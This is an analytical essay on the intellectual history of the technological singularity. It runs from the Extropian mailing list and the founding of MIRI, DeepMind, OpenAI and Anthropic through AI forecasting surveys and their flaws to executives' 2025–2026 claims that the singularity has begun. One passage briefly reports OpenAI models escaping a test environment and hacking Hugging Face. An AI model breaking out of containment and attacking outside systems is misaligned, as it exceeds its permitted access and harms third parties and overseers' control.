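The extropians' mailing list had a lasting influence. Hanson, Finney, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all took part, and *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* also names Minsky and Kurzweil as notable members. In September 1998, members spent two weeks debating Vinge's claim that people could not understand superhuman minds. The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, when its board declared its mission essentially complete.

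### From hastening the singularity to fearing it

Mark Potts, an Extropian who called himself Mark Plus, coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity. Yudkowsky later asked him for the word and redefined it to mean an activist. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), he wrote that a Singularitarian regards the singularity as possible, desirable and in no way mystical, and works to bring it about. He also meant the document to hold the community together and, as he admitted, to shape its members by "shaping the meme".

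He had thought for years about how to present the idea. In a 1996 message, which another member quoted in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, he advised against using the word "Extropian" unless necessary, because "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon".

In 2000 Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build a superintelligent machine quickly. Within about eight months he began to doubt that a highly intelligent machine would automatically be benevolent. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) contrasts a tradition going back to Kant, which holds that more rational beings understand morality better and are better able to act on it, with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that intelligence and morality are independent, so a machine could be brilliant at pursuing a terrible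 goal. Yudkowsky moved from a view like the Kantian one to the orthogonality thesis, and the institute began to study how to give a machine goals that would keep it friendly.

This reversal did not require him to change his forecast. If machines improve themselves as fast as Good expected, the goals of the first such machine could decide everything that happens afterwards. Whether that is a reason to build it quickly or a reason for alarm depends on whether its goals will be good.

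### Summits, a university and the laboratories

The institute held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford University in 2006 and held one every year until 2012. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky spoke there, as did critics such as Hofstadter. The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, helped fund the institute's work.

Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008 and opened it at NASA's Ames Research Center the following year. It awards no degrees and teaches short courses on fast-moving technologies, largely to executives and entrepreneurs. At the end of 2012 the university took over the Summit, and the Singularity Institute gave up its name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People who feared an intelligence explosion used the word "singularity" less and less, though the optimists kept it.

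By then the Summits had helped to start DeepMind, an AI company. Two of its three founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke at the 2010 Summit and met Thiel, whose fund became an early investor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the Singularity Institute, also invested early. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

Fear of Google's lead contributed to the founding of OpenAI in December 2015. In an email that May, which later became public in a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Tallinn led its first large funding round.

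Through these links, the movement gave the laboratories contacts, early money and a motive at a time when few investors took human-level AI seriously. The laboratories might still have existed without it, since neural networks succeeded for technical reasons and large companies would have had commercial reasons to develop them anyway.

### Bostrom replaces the trend with a survey

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) took the argument to a much wider audience. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) records that Bostrom's book became a bestseller and that Altman, Musk, Thiel and Bill Gates endorsed it. In 1998 Bostrom had used Moravec's method to estimate when hardware would match the brain. In *Superintelligence* he rejected the trend arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and turned instead to what AI researchers expected.

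His main evidence came from Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from 2012 and 2013. The two philosophers invited 549 people and received 170 replies. They asked respondents by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, assuming that science continued without major disruption. This is a lower standard than surpassing everyone at everything. The table gives the median answers.

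| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match or surpass people across a wide range of tasks. Fisher and Severini object that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences the survey's creators had organised. People who answer questions about AGI also tend to believe it is worth discussing. In Fisher and Severini's view, many of them had probably absorbed their expectations from writers like Kurzweil, so the survey gave those writers' predictions "an air of scientific credibility" while still reflecting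 their influence.

Comparing the separate groups partly tests this objection. The most cited researchers were the least likely to have been sampled because of an interest in AGI, and their median of 2050 is ten years later than that of the AGI conferences. The sampling therefore probably made the combined date earlier, but the estimate would still be around mid-century without the AGI enthusiasts. However, only 29 of the 100 most cited researchers replied, and those who thought the question foolish may have ignored it. The table also does not show where anyone's expectations came from. Fisher and Severini call that part of the objection likely but do not demonstrate it.

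Respondents also disagreed a great deal, which the medians don't show. The mean date for a 50 per cent chance was 2081, with a standard deviation of 153 years, because some people gave extremely late dates.

Bostrom concluded from the survey only that human-level machine intelligence had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century. He warned against reading much into the results and thought the medians gave too little probability to late dates. His critics Fisher and Severini overstate his conclusion when they report that he thought it likely by then. Most of his book concerns what a superintelligent machine would do and how people might control it, questions that do not depend on when it arrives.

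AI Impacts (2015) found that surveys give median dates about a decade later than predictions people volunteer in public, presumably because people who expect AI soon are keener to announce it. Surveys have the advantage of reducing this bias, but they give readers less to check. Readers can compare Kurzweil's doubling times with the price of a graphics card, but they can't check the reasoning behind a survey's median of 2040.

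### Whether believers assume inevitability

Fisher and Severini divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists treat the change as certain, and weak ones treat it as probable. Fisher and Severini trace the strong view to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He later extended the law to thought and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

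They find the same certainty in recent writing by laboratory leaders. In 2021 Altman described technological progress as exponential and the change it would bring as "unstoppable". Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's third founder, distances himself from the singularity movement in *The Coming Wave* (2023), but he too considers exponential growth certain. He sometimes explains it by demand, costs and incentives, and sometimes treats it as a property of technology itself. The second explanation assumes what it should prove, as does Kurzweil's description of the singularity as humanity's "destiny".

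The charge fits Vinge less well. In 1983 he was more certain that the singularity would arrive than how it would, and he called the means "not important". By 1993 he was arguing that superhuman machines would bring such a great advantage that if anyone could build them, someone would, whatever governments decided. This depends on the machines being possible, and Vinge later gave a talk on how the singularity might fail to happen. His claim about competition can also be tested against history. Many countries ban human reproductive cloning, for example, though cloning offers a government far less power than a superintelligent machine would.

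Fisher and Severini point out that believing AGI is inevitable can help make it so. A company that thinks its rivals will build AGI anyway has a reason to build it first. Altman used this reasoning in his 2015 email to Musk.

They overstate what a believer has to prove. They say anyone who expects AGI soon must show that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that historical patterns remain stable over the long term, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. Kurzweil's dates depend on all of this. Good's argument doesn't depend on long-term historical stability or steady exponential progress, because he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to break the earlier trend, and slower progress might only delay that machine.

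These questions are more open to evidence than the two authors claim. They cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which bears directly on whether progress can keep accelerating. They also test the skeptics' curves. Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet in the early 2000s and expected use to level off at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it has since reached about 92 per cent.

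### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attribute the race for AGI to ideology. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal First Monday in 2024, they group seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want intelligence to spread through the universe. The rationalists are a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on how to reason well. Effective altruists try to do the most good with the resources they have, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future.

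Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and a vision of utopia, and that they inherited some of their ideas from twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading British eugenicist. Gebru and Torres also argue that the vision of utopia leads companies to build systems with no defined purpose, which nobody can test properly for safety, and that building them harms people with little power.

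The Extropian mailing list shows that the memberships did overlap, and some of its members' writing supports the charge about eugenics. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist message he had sent to the list in the 1990s. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recounts an exchange in which someone refused to compare failed strains of reptiles with people at the bottom of society. Moravec answered, "But I would." Goertzel thought remarks like this made Extropianism look like a dangerous fringe philosophy.

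James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023, when the acronym was already circulating, that the thesis works like a conspiracy theory. They said it relies on guilt by association and ignores the left-wing strands of these movements. Ozy Brennan objected in the magazine Asterisk in 2024 that the label lumps together people with very different views.

The critics are right that the bundle obscures an important disagreement. Kurzweil welcomes superhuman machines, whereas Yudkowsky wants governments to stop anyone from building them. If both men share an ideology, that ideology alone can't explain why a company builds AGI. Profit is another obvious reason, particularly for the large companies that have paid for most of the computing.

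Shared ancestry is also weak evidence about whether an idea is correct. Statisticians still use methods that the eugenicist Ronald Fisher invented. But the point about testing does not depend on ancestry. A company can check whether a program reads X-rays accurately, but it can't list every situation in which people might use a system that is meant to do any task.

### The comparison with religion

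Other critics regard the singularity as a religious idea in technical language. The novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase for it, "the Rapture for nerds," refers to the belief that God will lift the faithful to heaven at the end of the world. Kurzweil made the comparison easier by answering "Not yet" when documentary makers asked him whether God exists.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found the same pattern in Moravec and Kurzweil as in ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In both, the writers feel alienated from the present world, expect a perfect new one to replace it, and believe people will enter it in purified bodies, which for Moravec and Kurzweil are machines. Geraci also thought such promises helped robotics and AI win public support and funding.

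The philosopher John Gray made a more hostile version of the argument in *The Immortalization Commission* (2011). He placed Kurzweil in the same tradition as Victorian gentlemen who sought messages from the dead and Bolsheviks who hoped that science would conquer death. He argued that all of them wanted science to provide the escape from mortality that religion had once promised.

Abou Farman, an anthropologist who did fieldwork among people seeking to live forever, disagrees with this kind of explanation. In *On Not Dying* (2020), he treats their hopes as a product of secular thought. Someone who believes the mind is information in a brain and that nothing survives the brain's death has a secular reason to try to preserve that information.

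A thought experiment called Roko's Basilisk is an extreme example of the resemblance to religion. In 2010 an anonymous contributor to Yudkowsky's website LessWrong suggested that a future superintelligence, though otherwise benevolent, might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post. Readers soon noticed the argument's similarity to Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because of what unbelievers stand to lose.

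None of this refutes the argument for an intelligence explosion. A forecast that an asteroid will destroy a city also resembles an ancient prophecy, but people would still be right to check the astronomers' measurements. Müller sees clear religious undertones in talk of omniscient beings and immortality, and asks how anyone could know the ways of the omniscient. But he thinks the singularity is worth discussing even if it is very unlikely, because its consequences would be so great and the doubters might be wrong.

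The comparison does give a reason to treat believers' testimony with care. If people accept the singularity because they want to escape death, the number of believers is poor evidence that it will happen. The dates they predict should also tend to fall just before they would otherwise die, which researchers can test.

### What 95 predictions show

Kevin Kelly, who criticised Kurzweil's chart of milestones, named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the law on a database compiled by two researchers at the Singularity Institute. The database contained 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range.

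The researchers could estimate how long the predictor would live for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22 per cent, put human-level AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. In an earlier count, Sotala assumed that most people live to 80 and found that 31 predictions put AI before the predictor's expected death and 34 put it after.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a simpler check on a later version of the data. If people predicted that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, a 30-year-old would expect it in about 50 years and a 70-year-old in about 10, so age and predicted waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was −0.017, close to zero.

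Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether predictors tend to place AI about twenty years ahead. Such a date is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but most careers would end before it could be proved wrong. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others. They called this weak evidence of a preference for such dates. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that predictions made before and after 2000 placed AI a similar number of years ahead, so the expected date had moved later as time passed.

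Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. This was a mistake, as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained and both authors accepted. They had apparently misread a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, rather than whether the predictor was an expert. As a result, Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by the predictors' fields:

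| Predictors | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, though the numbers in each are small. AGI researchers are the most optimistic, either because they know the most or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose that field. The table doesn't show which, and the same problem affects the early date given by participants at the AGI conferences in Müller and Bostrom's survey. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, still repeats the original mistake, despite its correction, that expert predictions are indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

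A third comparison in the study has a different flaw. Armstrong and Sotala found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest, and suggested that current predictions might suffer from the same errors. But a prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it named a date less than 42 years ahead. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that failed predictions are therefore disproportionately short-range. So the resemblance does not show that newer predictions are equally bad.

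Armstrong and Sotala have a general reason for doubting the dates that does not depend on the spreadsheet. Experts tend to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, but people who predict when human-level AI will arrive get no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", steady work whose duration managers can often estimate, from insight, which nobody can schedule. A forecast based on Moore's law treats AI as grind, so the forecaster has to show that no new insight is needed, but many did not try to.

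The test of lifetimes also left out predictions of uploading, which might save people from dying, as human-level AI by itself would not. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reportedly collected public predictions of uploading and found that each person's date matched the year they would turn seventy, but nobody kept her data. Kurzweil's dates fit this pattern poorly, since he would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, though he expects medicine to keep him alive until then.

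## The claims of 2025 and 2026 that the singularity has begun

The dates that Armstrong and Sotala collected were all still in the future when people gave them. Starting in 2025, the heads of several AI companies said that the singularity was near, and then that it had already started. They made these claims mostly in posts, podcasts and letters, and few of them explained what they meant by "singularity".

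### The declarations in order

Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted a six-word story on X on 4 January 2025: "near the singularity; unclear which side." According to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman rings in 2025 with cryptic, concerning tweet* (2025), he added minutes later that it was about one of two things. One was the simulation hypothesis, the idea that people live in a computer simulation, and the other was the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment of a takeoff happens. Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, declared on 23 February that "We are on the event horizon of the singularity", a remark quoted by the mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

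In June, Altman (2025) went further in *The Gentle Singularity*: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Fortune (2025) took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman was more cautious. He called people's use of AI tools to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" because no system was rewriting its own code without help. He also described two slower loops: the value AI creates pays for more data centres, and robots might one day run whole supply chains and build more robots. He expected the people living through all this to find it "impressive but manageable".

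The claims became blunter in 2026:

- **January:** Musk said "we have entered the singularity", as Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports.
- **May:** Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*
- **July:** Altman told a podcast, released on 25 July, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI had just revealed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances that included the hack, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports.
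- **August:** Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity". They admitted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked".
- **October:** Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that "the singularity is here".
- **November:** Musk wrote on 22 November, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", the words in the headline of El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). On the same day Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted that "superintelligence is arriving", as Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, reports.

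Stripe had figures to support its founders' claim. Kahn reports that the number of companies formed through Stripe's incorporation service more than doubled from January. New sign-ups rose by 50 per cent in a year, and the median new customer in 2026 was earning 50 per cent more than the median new customer in 2025 had at the same stage. An analysis of American census data also found about 20 per cent more one-person firms than in 2025, while the formation of larger firms barely changed. AI has probably made it much easier to start a company alone. But some of the new firms' revenue may have come from older competitors, and national output and productivity were still within their normal range when the Stanford Digital Economy Lab checked them in July.

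### From a break to a period

The speakers use one word for several of the older ideas.

| Speaker | Nearest older meaning | Sign the speaker pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | Accelerating change, with an early feedback loop | AI tools that help to build better AI |
| Musk, July 2026 | Unclear | Recent AI advances, including the Hugging Face hack |
| The Collisons, August 2026 | Accelerating change | More new companies, growing faster |
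| Clark, October 2026 | Accelerating change, in Vinge's words | AI contributing to several sciences |
| Musk, November 2026 | Superintelligence | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis |

Hassabis's "foothills" are hard to place, though the metaphor suggests that the steep part is still to come.

The meaning of the event horizon has changed too. Vinge's comparison was about what people can foresee. Altman can hardly mean that, because he went on to predict novel insights from AI in 2026 and useful robots in 2027. He seems to mean that there is no way back, since nothing that crosses a black hole's horizon can return. Bostrom uses the image the same way in a Business Insider interview quoted by The Week. Someone who falls into a black hole may cross the horizon without noticing, yet is cut off from the rest of the universe for ever.

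If people would feel nothing when the singularity began, ordinary daily life is no evidence for or against its having begun. Anyone who claims that the change is irreversible therefore has to show that people could no longer stop it. The evidence from 2026 suggests that they still could. OpenAI was able to shut down the models that attacked Hugging Face, and Wang, who expects superintelligence soon, insists that "this path is not inevitable".

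All the recent declarations fit Vinge's soft takeoff, whose beginning people might dispute, rather than his hard takeoff. Because a soft takeoff needs no sudden break, the claim that one has begun is easier to believe but also harder to refute. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that if the transformation is gradual, as Altman describes it, people could treat each new AI capability as another sign that it has arrived.

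The neuroscientist Anil Seth warned against trusting the sense of being at a turning point. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he says that an exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from any point on it. Altman had made the same observation in 2025, but took it as a reason to expect a gentle transition. Both men are describing the missing knee in Kurzweil's graphs. An exponential curve has no point where it suddenly turns upward, so nobody could read a date like the Collisons' 1 January off it.

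### Clark's lecture to the IMF

Clark made the fullest case for the claim on 17 October 2026, in the Per Jacobsson lecture at the IMF's annual meeting in Bangkok, and published the text in his newsletter (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). He defined the singularity as a time when AI drastically speeds up scientific and technical progress, so that people find it hard to keep up. He said that 2026 had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun".

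Clark's argument starts from the falling productivity of research. AI could reverse this by adding researchers who don't have to be raised and trained. He opened his speech by listing his credentials: he was a human being, there was one of him, and it had taken almost 40 years to build the experience to give the speech. He later asked what it would mean to run hundreds or thousands of copies of him at once, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). Defenders of Good's argument give Thorstad much the same answer, and the objection about bottlenecks applies to both their answer and Clark's argument.

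Clark's evidence came from several fields. In software, he said, AI systems were already more capable and efficient than the vast majority of engineers. In mathematics, AI had proposed solutions to famous open problems, and had often supplied the central ideas. Biologists had used it to design viruses from scratch and to find possible drugs, and it could increasingly run laboratory equipment remotely. He was most struck that all these uses relied on the same underlying technology, and mostly on the same kind of general model. The examples are not equally strong evidence of speed, because a drug that AI helped to design still has to go through trials in patients, whereas a mathematical proof only has to be checked.

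Clark also put the singularity in the present but most of the acceleration in the future. He told his audience to expect the pace of science as a whole to rise "in the coming years". Because he defines the singularity by that pace, his examples are more reasons to expect one than evidence that one has begun. In a conversation that Wisdom of Crowds recorded earlier in 2026, he said that, if pressed, he would name 2028 as the year when AI might start to design its own successors. By his account, the singularity would therefore have begun about two years before the process that Good and Vinge expected to cause it.

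Clark also cited an extreme case, modelled by Anthropic's economists, in which American output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is an increase of 43 per cent (not nearly 50, as Asianet Newsable reports), or about 9 per cent a year, and less if the larger figure includes inflation. Such growth would be astonishing in a rich country, but it is less than half of the 20 per cent a year that Nordhaus required for a singularity and under a third of what economists call explosive. China grew at close to 10 per cent a year for three decades while it was catching up with richer countries. Clark quoted Vinge's description of the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded", but his extreme case came from an economic model and stayed within the range of growth that has already occurred.

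### What the speakers gain, and what the sceptics answer

Most of these speakers gain if others believe them. Altman, Musk, Hassabis, Wang and Clark help run companies that build AI. The Collisons were writing to their investors, and Stripe does business with the new firms they described. Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion this year, largely on AI infrastructure, according to Lichtenberg. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that Musk and the AI companies were "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat".

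An interest like this makes a statement weaker evidence, but the statement could still be true, because the same companies would also announce a real singularity. The interest also doesn't reliably predict who will make the claim. Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, which sells chips to almost everyone in the race, yet he dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious machines as speculative and "made up", according to The Week. Bold claims can also bring trouble. After Wang's post, commentators on the American left and right demanded that politicians step in. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry-wide cap on AI development.

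Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, complained that none of the executives had defined the term. The objection was sound for Altman and Musk, but Clark supplied a definition in October. Marcus wrote that by any definition "we just are not actually there yet." He argued that people could still switch the systems off, and that employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly rehiring. He doubts that later generations will look back on any single moment as the singularity, and is sure that no such moment will come this decade.

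The rehiring Marcus cited suggests that machines can't yet do everything those workers did, so it counts against the claim that they surpass humans in everything. It is weak evidence against Clark's version, since research could speed up while customer service still needed people. Marcus was thinking of Good's machine, which can do anything an expert can do and much more, and he called the idea that AI had passed that point "laughable".

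Crowcroft blamed the Hugging Face hack on incompetence, because engineers have long known how to isolate a system under test, and the logs showed only tedious, unskilled automation. Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would involve AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, whereas these models were still trying to complete a task that people had given them. Both objections are good reasons not to treat the hack as a sign of superintelligence, but they don't make it harmless, since a machine can do damage while pursuing a goal that people gave it.

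Crowcroft conceded that improving AI mainly by using AI was "certainly a thing slowly arriving", but said that people had used tools to make better tools since the age of flint. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether this feedback loop will run away, because in Moravec's mixed case such a loop looks ordinary until shortly before it does.

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz made a different criticism, that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine "when very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine". He was objecting to the word "gentle", and a person can agree with Altman about how fast AI will advance and still fear the outcome.

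### Ten days in November

Musk and Wang were reacting to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 after roughly six weeks of work with the company's model, Claude, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). He initially released it without an ordinary paper, as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

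*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes how Rubinstein tested the proof on computers at the University of Waterloo. He compiled all 175,187 files, searched them for hidden assumptions and ran the proof through Lean's own checker, then through a second checker that other programmers had written independently. Neither checker found an error. Other mathematicians have since cut the proof to about 76,000 lines.

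These checks leave little doubt about the result, but they can't show how much of it was Claude's work. Alpöge says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he directed the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. James Maynard, a Fields Medallist, was "super excited" but noted that no human yet fully understood the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not decided whether to pay, because it wrote its rules before anyone expected help from AI.

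Other results from the same ten days are less secure. A physicist at OpenAI wrote an 83-page paper on quantum gravity with the company's GPT-6 Astra model, and VentureBeat describes the paper as unverified and contested. In another project, a physicist supplied the strategy for putting the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid, and Astra led the detailed proof. He called the outcome "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". Anthropic and OpenAI also released, on the same day, rival proofs that two classes of algebraic problems differ in difficulty. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what readers think it means. Only AI systems had checked whether Anthropic's formal statement had the intended meaning.

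LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk with a list of things machines still could not do. In NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he notes that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours of practice. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". One reader replied that the 17-year-old also had 17 years of training. That makes the comparison too favorable to people, but cars still can't drive themselves in all conditions. A machine that proves the Riemann hypothesis but cannot drive in all conditions falls short of superintelligence as Good, Bostrom and Meta's founder have defined it.

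Mathematics comes closer to Clark's definition than any other field, because machines are producing results faster than people can absorb them. In October OpenAI released 722 papers from an unreleased model, addressing more than 370 open problems, and some mathematicians expected to need months or years to work through them, as Kahn reports. But a computer can check a proof, and Ord thinks that recent progress in AI has depended heavily on tasks whose results can be checked this way. The speed of progress in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to fields that depend on clinical trials or telescope observations.

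In October, Klainerman denied that proofs were the main purpose of mathematics. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then found the structure that explains why, and mathematicians have built on his theory ever since, while largely forgetting Abel's argument. Klainerman doubts that a machine trained to improve a score could make a discovery like Galois's, and asks what score would have led to calculus or the theory of evolution. It's too early to say whether the Riemann proof contains a new idea of that kind, because people don't yet understand it.

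### How much AI research AI does

An intelligence explosion requires progress in designing AI. A proof about prime numbers does not by itself make the next AI model better, and the evidence of progress in AI design is much less dramatic.

Klainerman separates three achievements that people call self-improvement. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, but people designed its learning method, which never changed. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly modifies its own coding software and tests the results, and some changes also make it better at finding further changes. AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train its own underlying language model. Klainerman thinks none of these comes close to self-sustaining acceleration. He compares the problem to making life in a laboratory, where chemists can produce many of the parts but not a cell that keeps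 itself going.

The comparison is a good argument against the claim that machines already improve themselves without people. It is a weaker argument against claims about improvement loops that include people, as all present ones do. Such a loop can speed up for a long time before it could run without them, if it ever can.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. That estimate rose from below 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic has an interest in the result and used its own models to make the ratings, so they may be biased. A constant bias would distort the estimated share more than its rise, but nobody outside the company has shown that any bias was constant.

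The index also measures who does the work, not how fast the field advances. Suppose the 26 per cent once took 26 per cent of researchers' time, and Claude now did it instantly. If everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger if Claude also made it practical to run experiments that nobody would have run otherwise, or smaller if people spent much of the saved time checking its work.

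The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes Anthropic's tests of the model it released in September, is consistent with this modest estimate. It found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, which does not rule out a smaller speed-up. A month later, Clark said that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. Together, these findings suggest that writing code was not the main constraint on research, or that much of the new code adds little.

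Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* reports that Anthropic delegates a growing share of its development work to AI agents, but that no AI has developed its own successor without people. Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but thinks today's systems lack the ability to keep learning. He compares using one to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". This is a serious handicap for a system meant to replace researchers, who build up know-how over months of failed experiments.

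Wang is more confident. Lichtenberg reports that he predicts AI models will be able to take over AI research completely, and that he sees the remaining obstacles as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He meant that these were smaller problems than intelligence. But experiments help to set the generation time, and according to Ord, the speed of the whole loop depends on that time.

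Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how much AI speeds up research compared with how much harder each further improvement is to find. Anthropic's figures don't include this comparison, so a rise from 1 to 26 per cent is consistent with both a process about to run away and one that will slow down once Claude has taken over the easier tasks.

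## Surpassing humans in every respect and surpassing them on tests

To surpass humans in everything, machines would have to overtake them in more than AI research. Writers on the singularity disagree about which other activities matter, and even about what will surpass humans.

| Author | What surpasses whom | In what respect | Cause | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Machines surpass the human race | Power and self-control | People keep building more useful machines | In the course of ages |
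| Good, 1965 | A machine surpasses the cleverest person | All intellectual activities | People build the first one, which designs better ones | Probably by 2000 |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Machines surpass all computer scientists together | Computer science | Machines do the research that makes computing cheaper | About 2036, in one example |
| Vinge, 1993 | Computers, networks or enhanced people surpass ordinary people | Quality and speed of thought | Mainly better hardware | 2005 to 2030 |
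| Moravec, 1990s | Robots surpass people | Every job, then intelligence in general | Cheaper computing | 2040 to 2050 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | People merged with machines surpass all of today's brains | Computing power, a billionfold | Exponential growth of information technology | 2045 |
| Hanson, 2008 | Copies of brains match human workers | Most mental work, at a lower price | Brain scanning and cheaper computers | No firm date |
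| Chalmers, 2010 | AI++ surpasses the most intelligent person | Intelligence | Each system designs a better one | Within centuries |
| Clark, 2026 | Science moves too fast for people to keep up | Pace of research | AI adds researchers | Already begun |

In several rows, the proposed cause is narrower than the predicted result. Moravec assumes that all other abilities will rise with computing power, and Good assumes that they will rise with skill in design. Hanson and Clark rely least on this kind of assumption, because an economy or a science could speed up enormously even if people stayed ahead in some fields.

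### From one task to every respect

The weakest claim of superiority is that a machine surpasses humans at a single task. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 showed only that a machine could beat the best human at chess.

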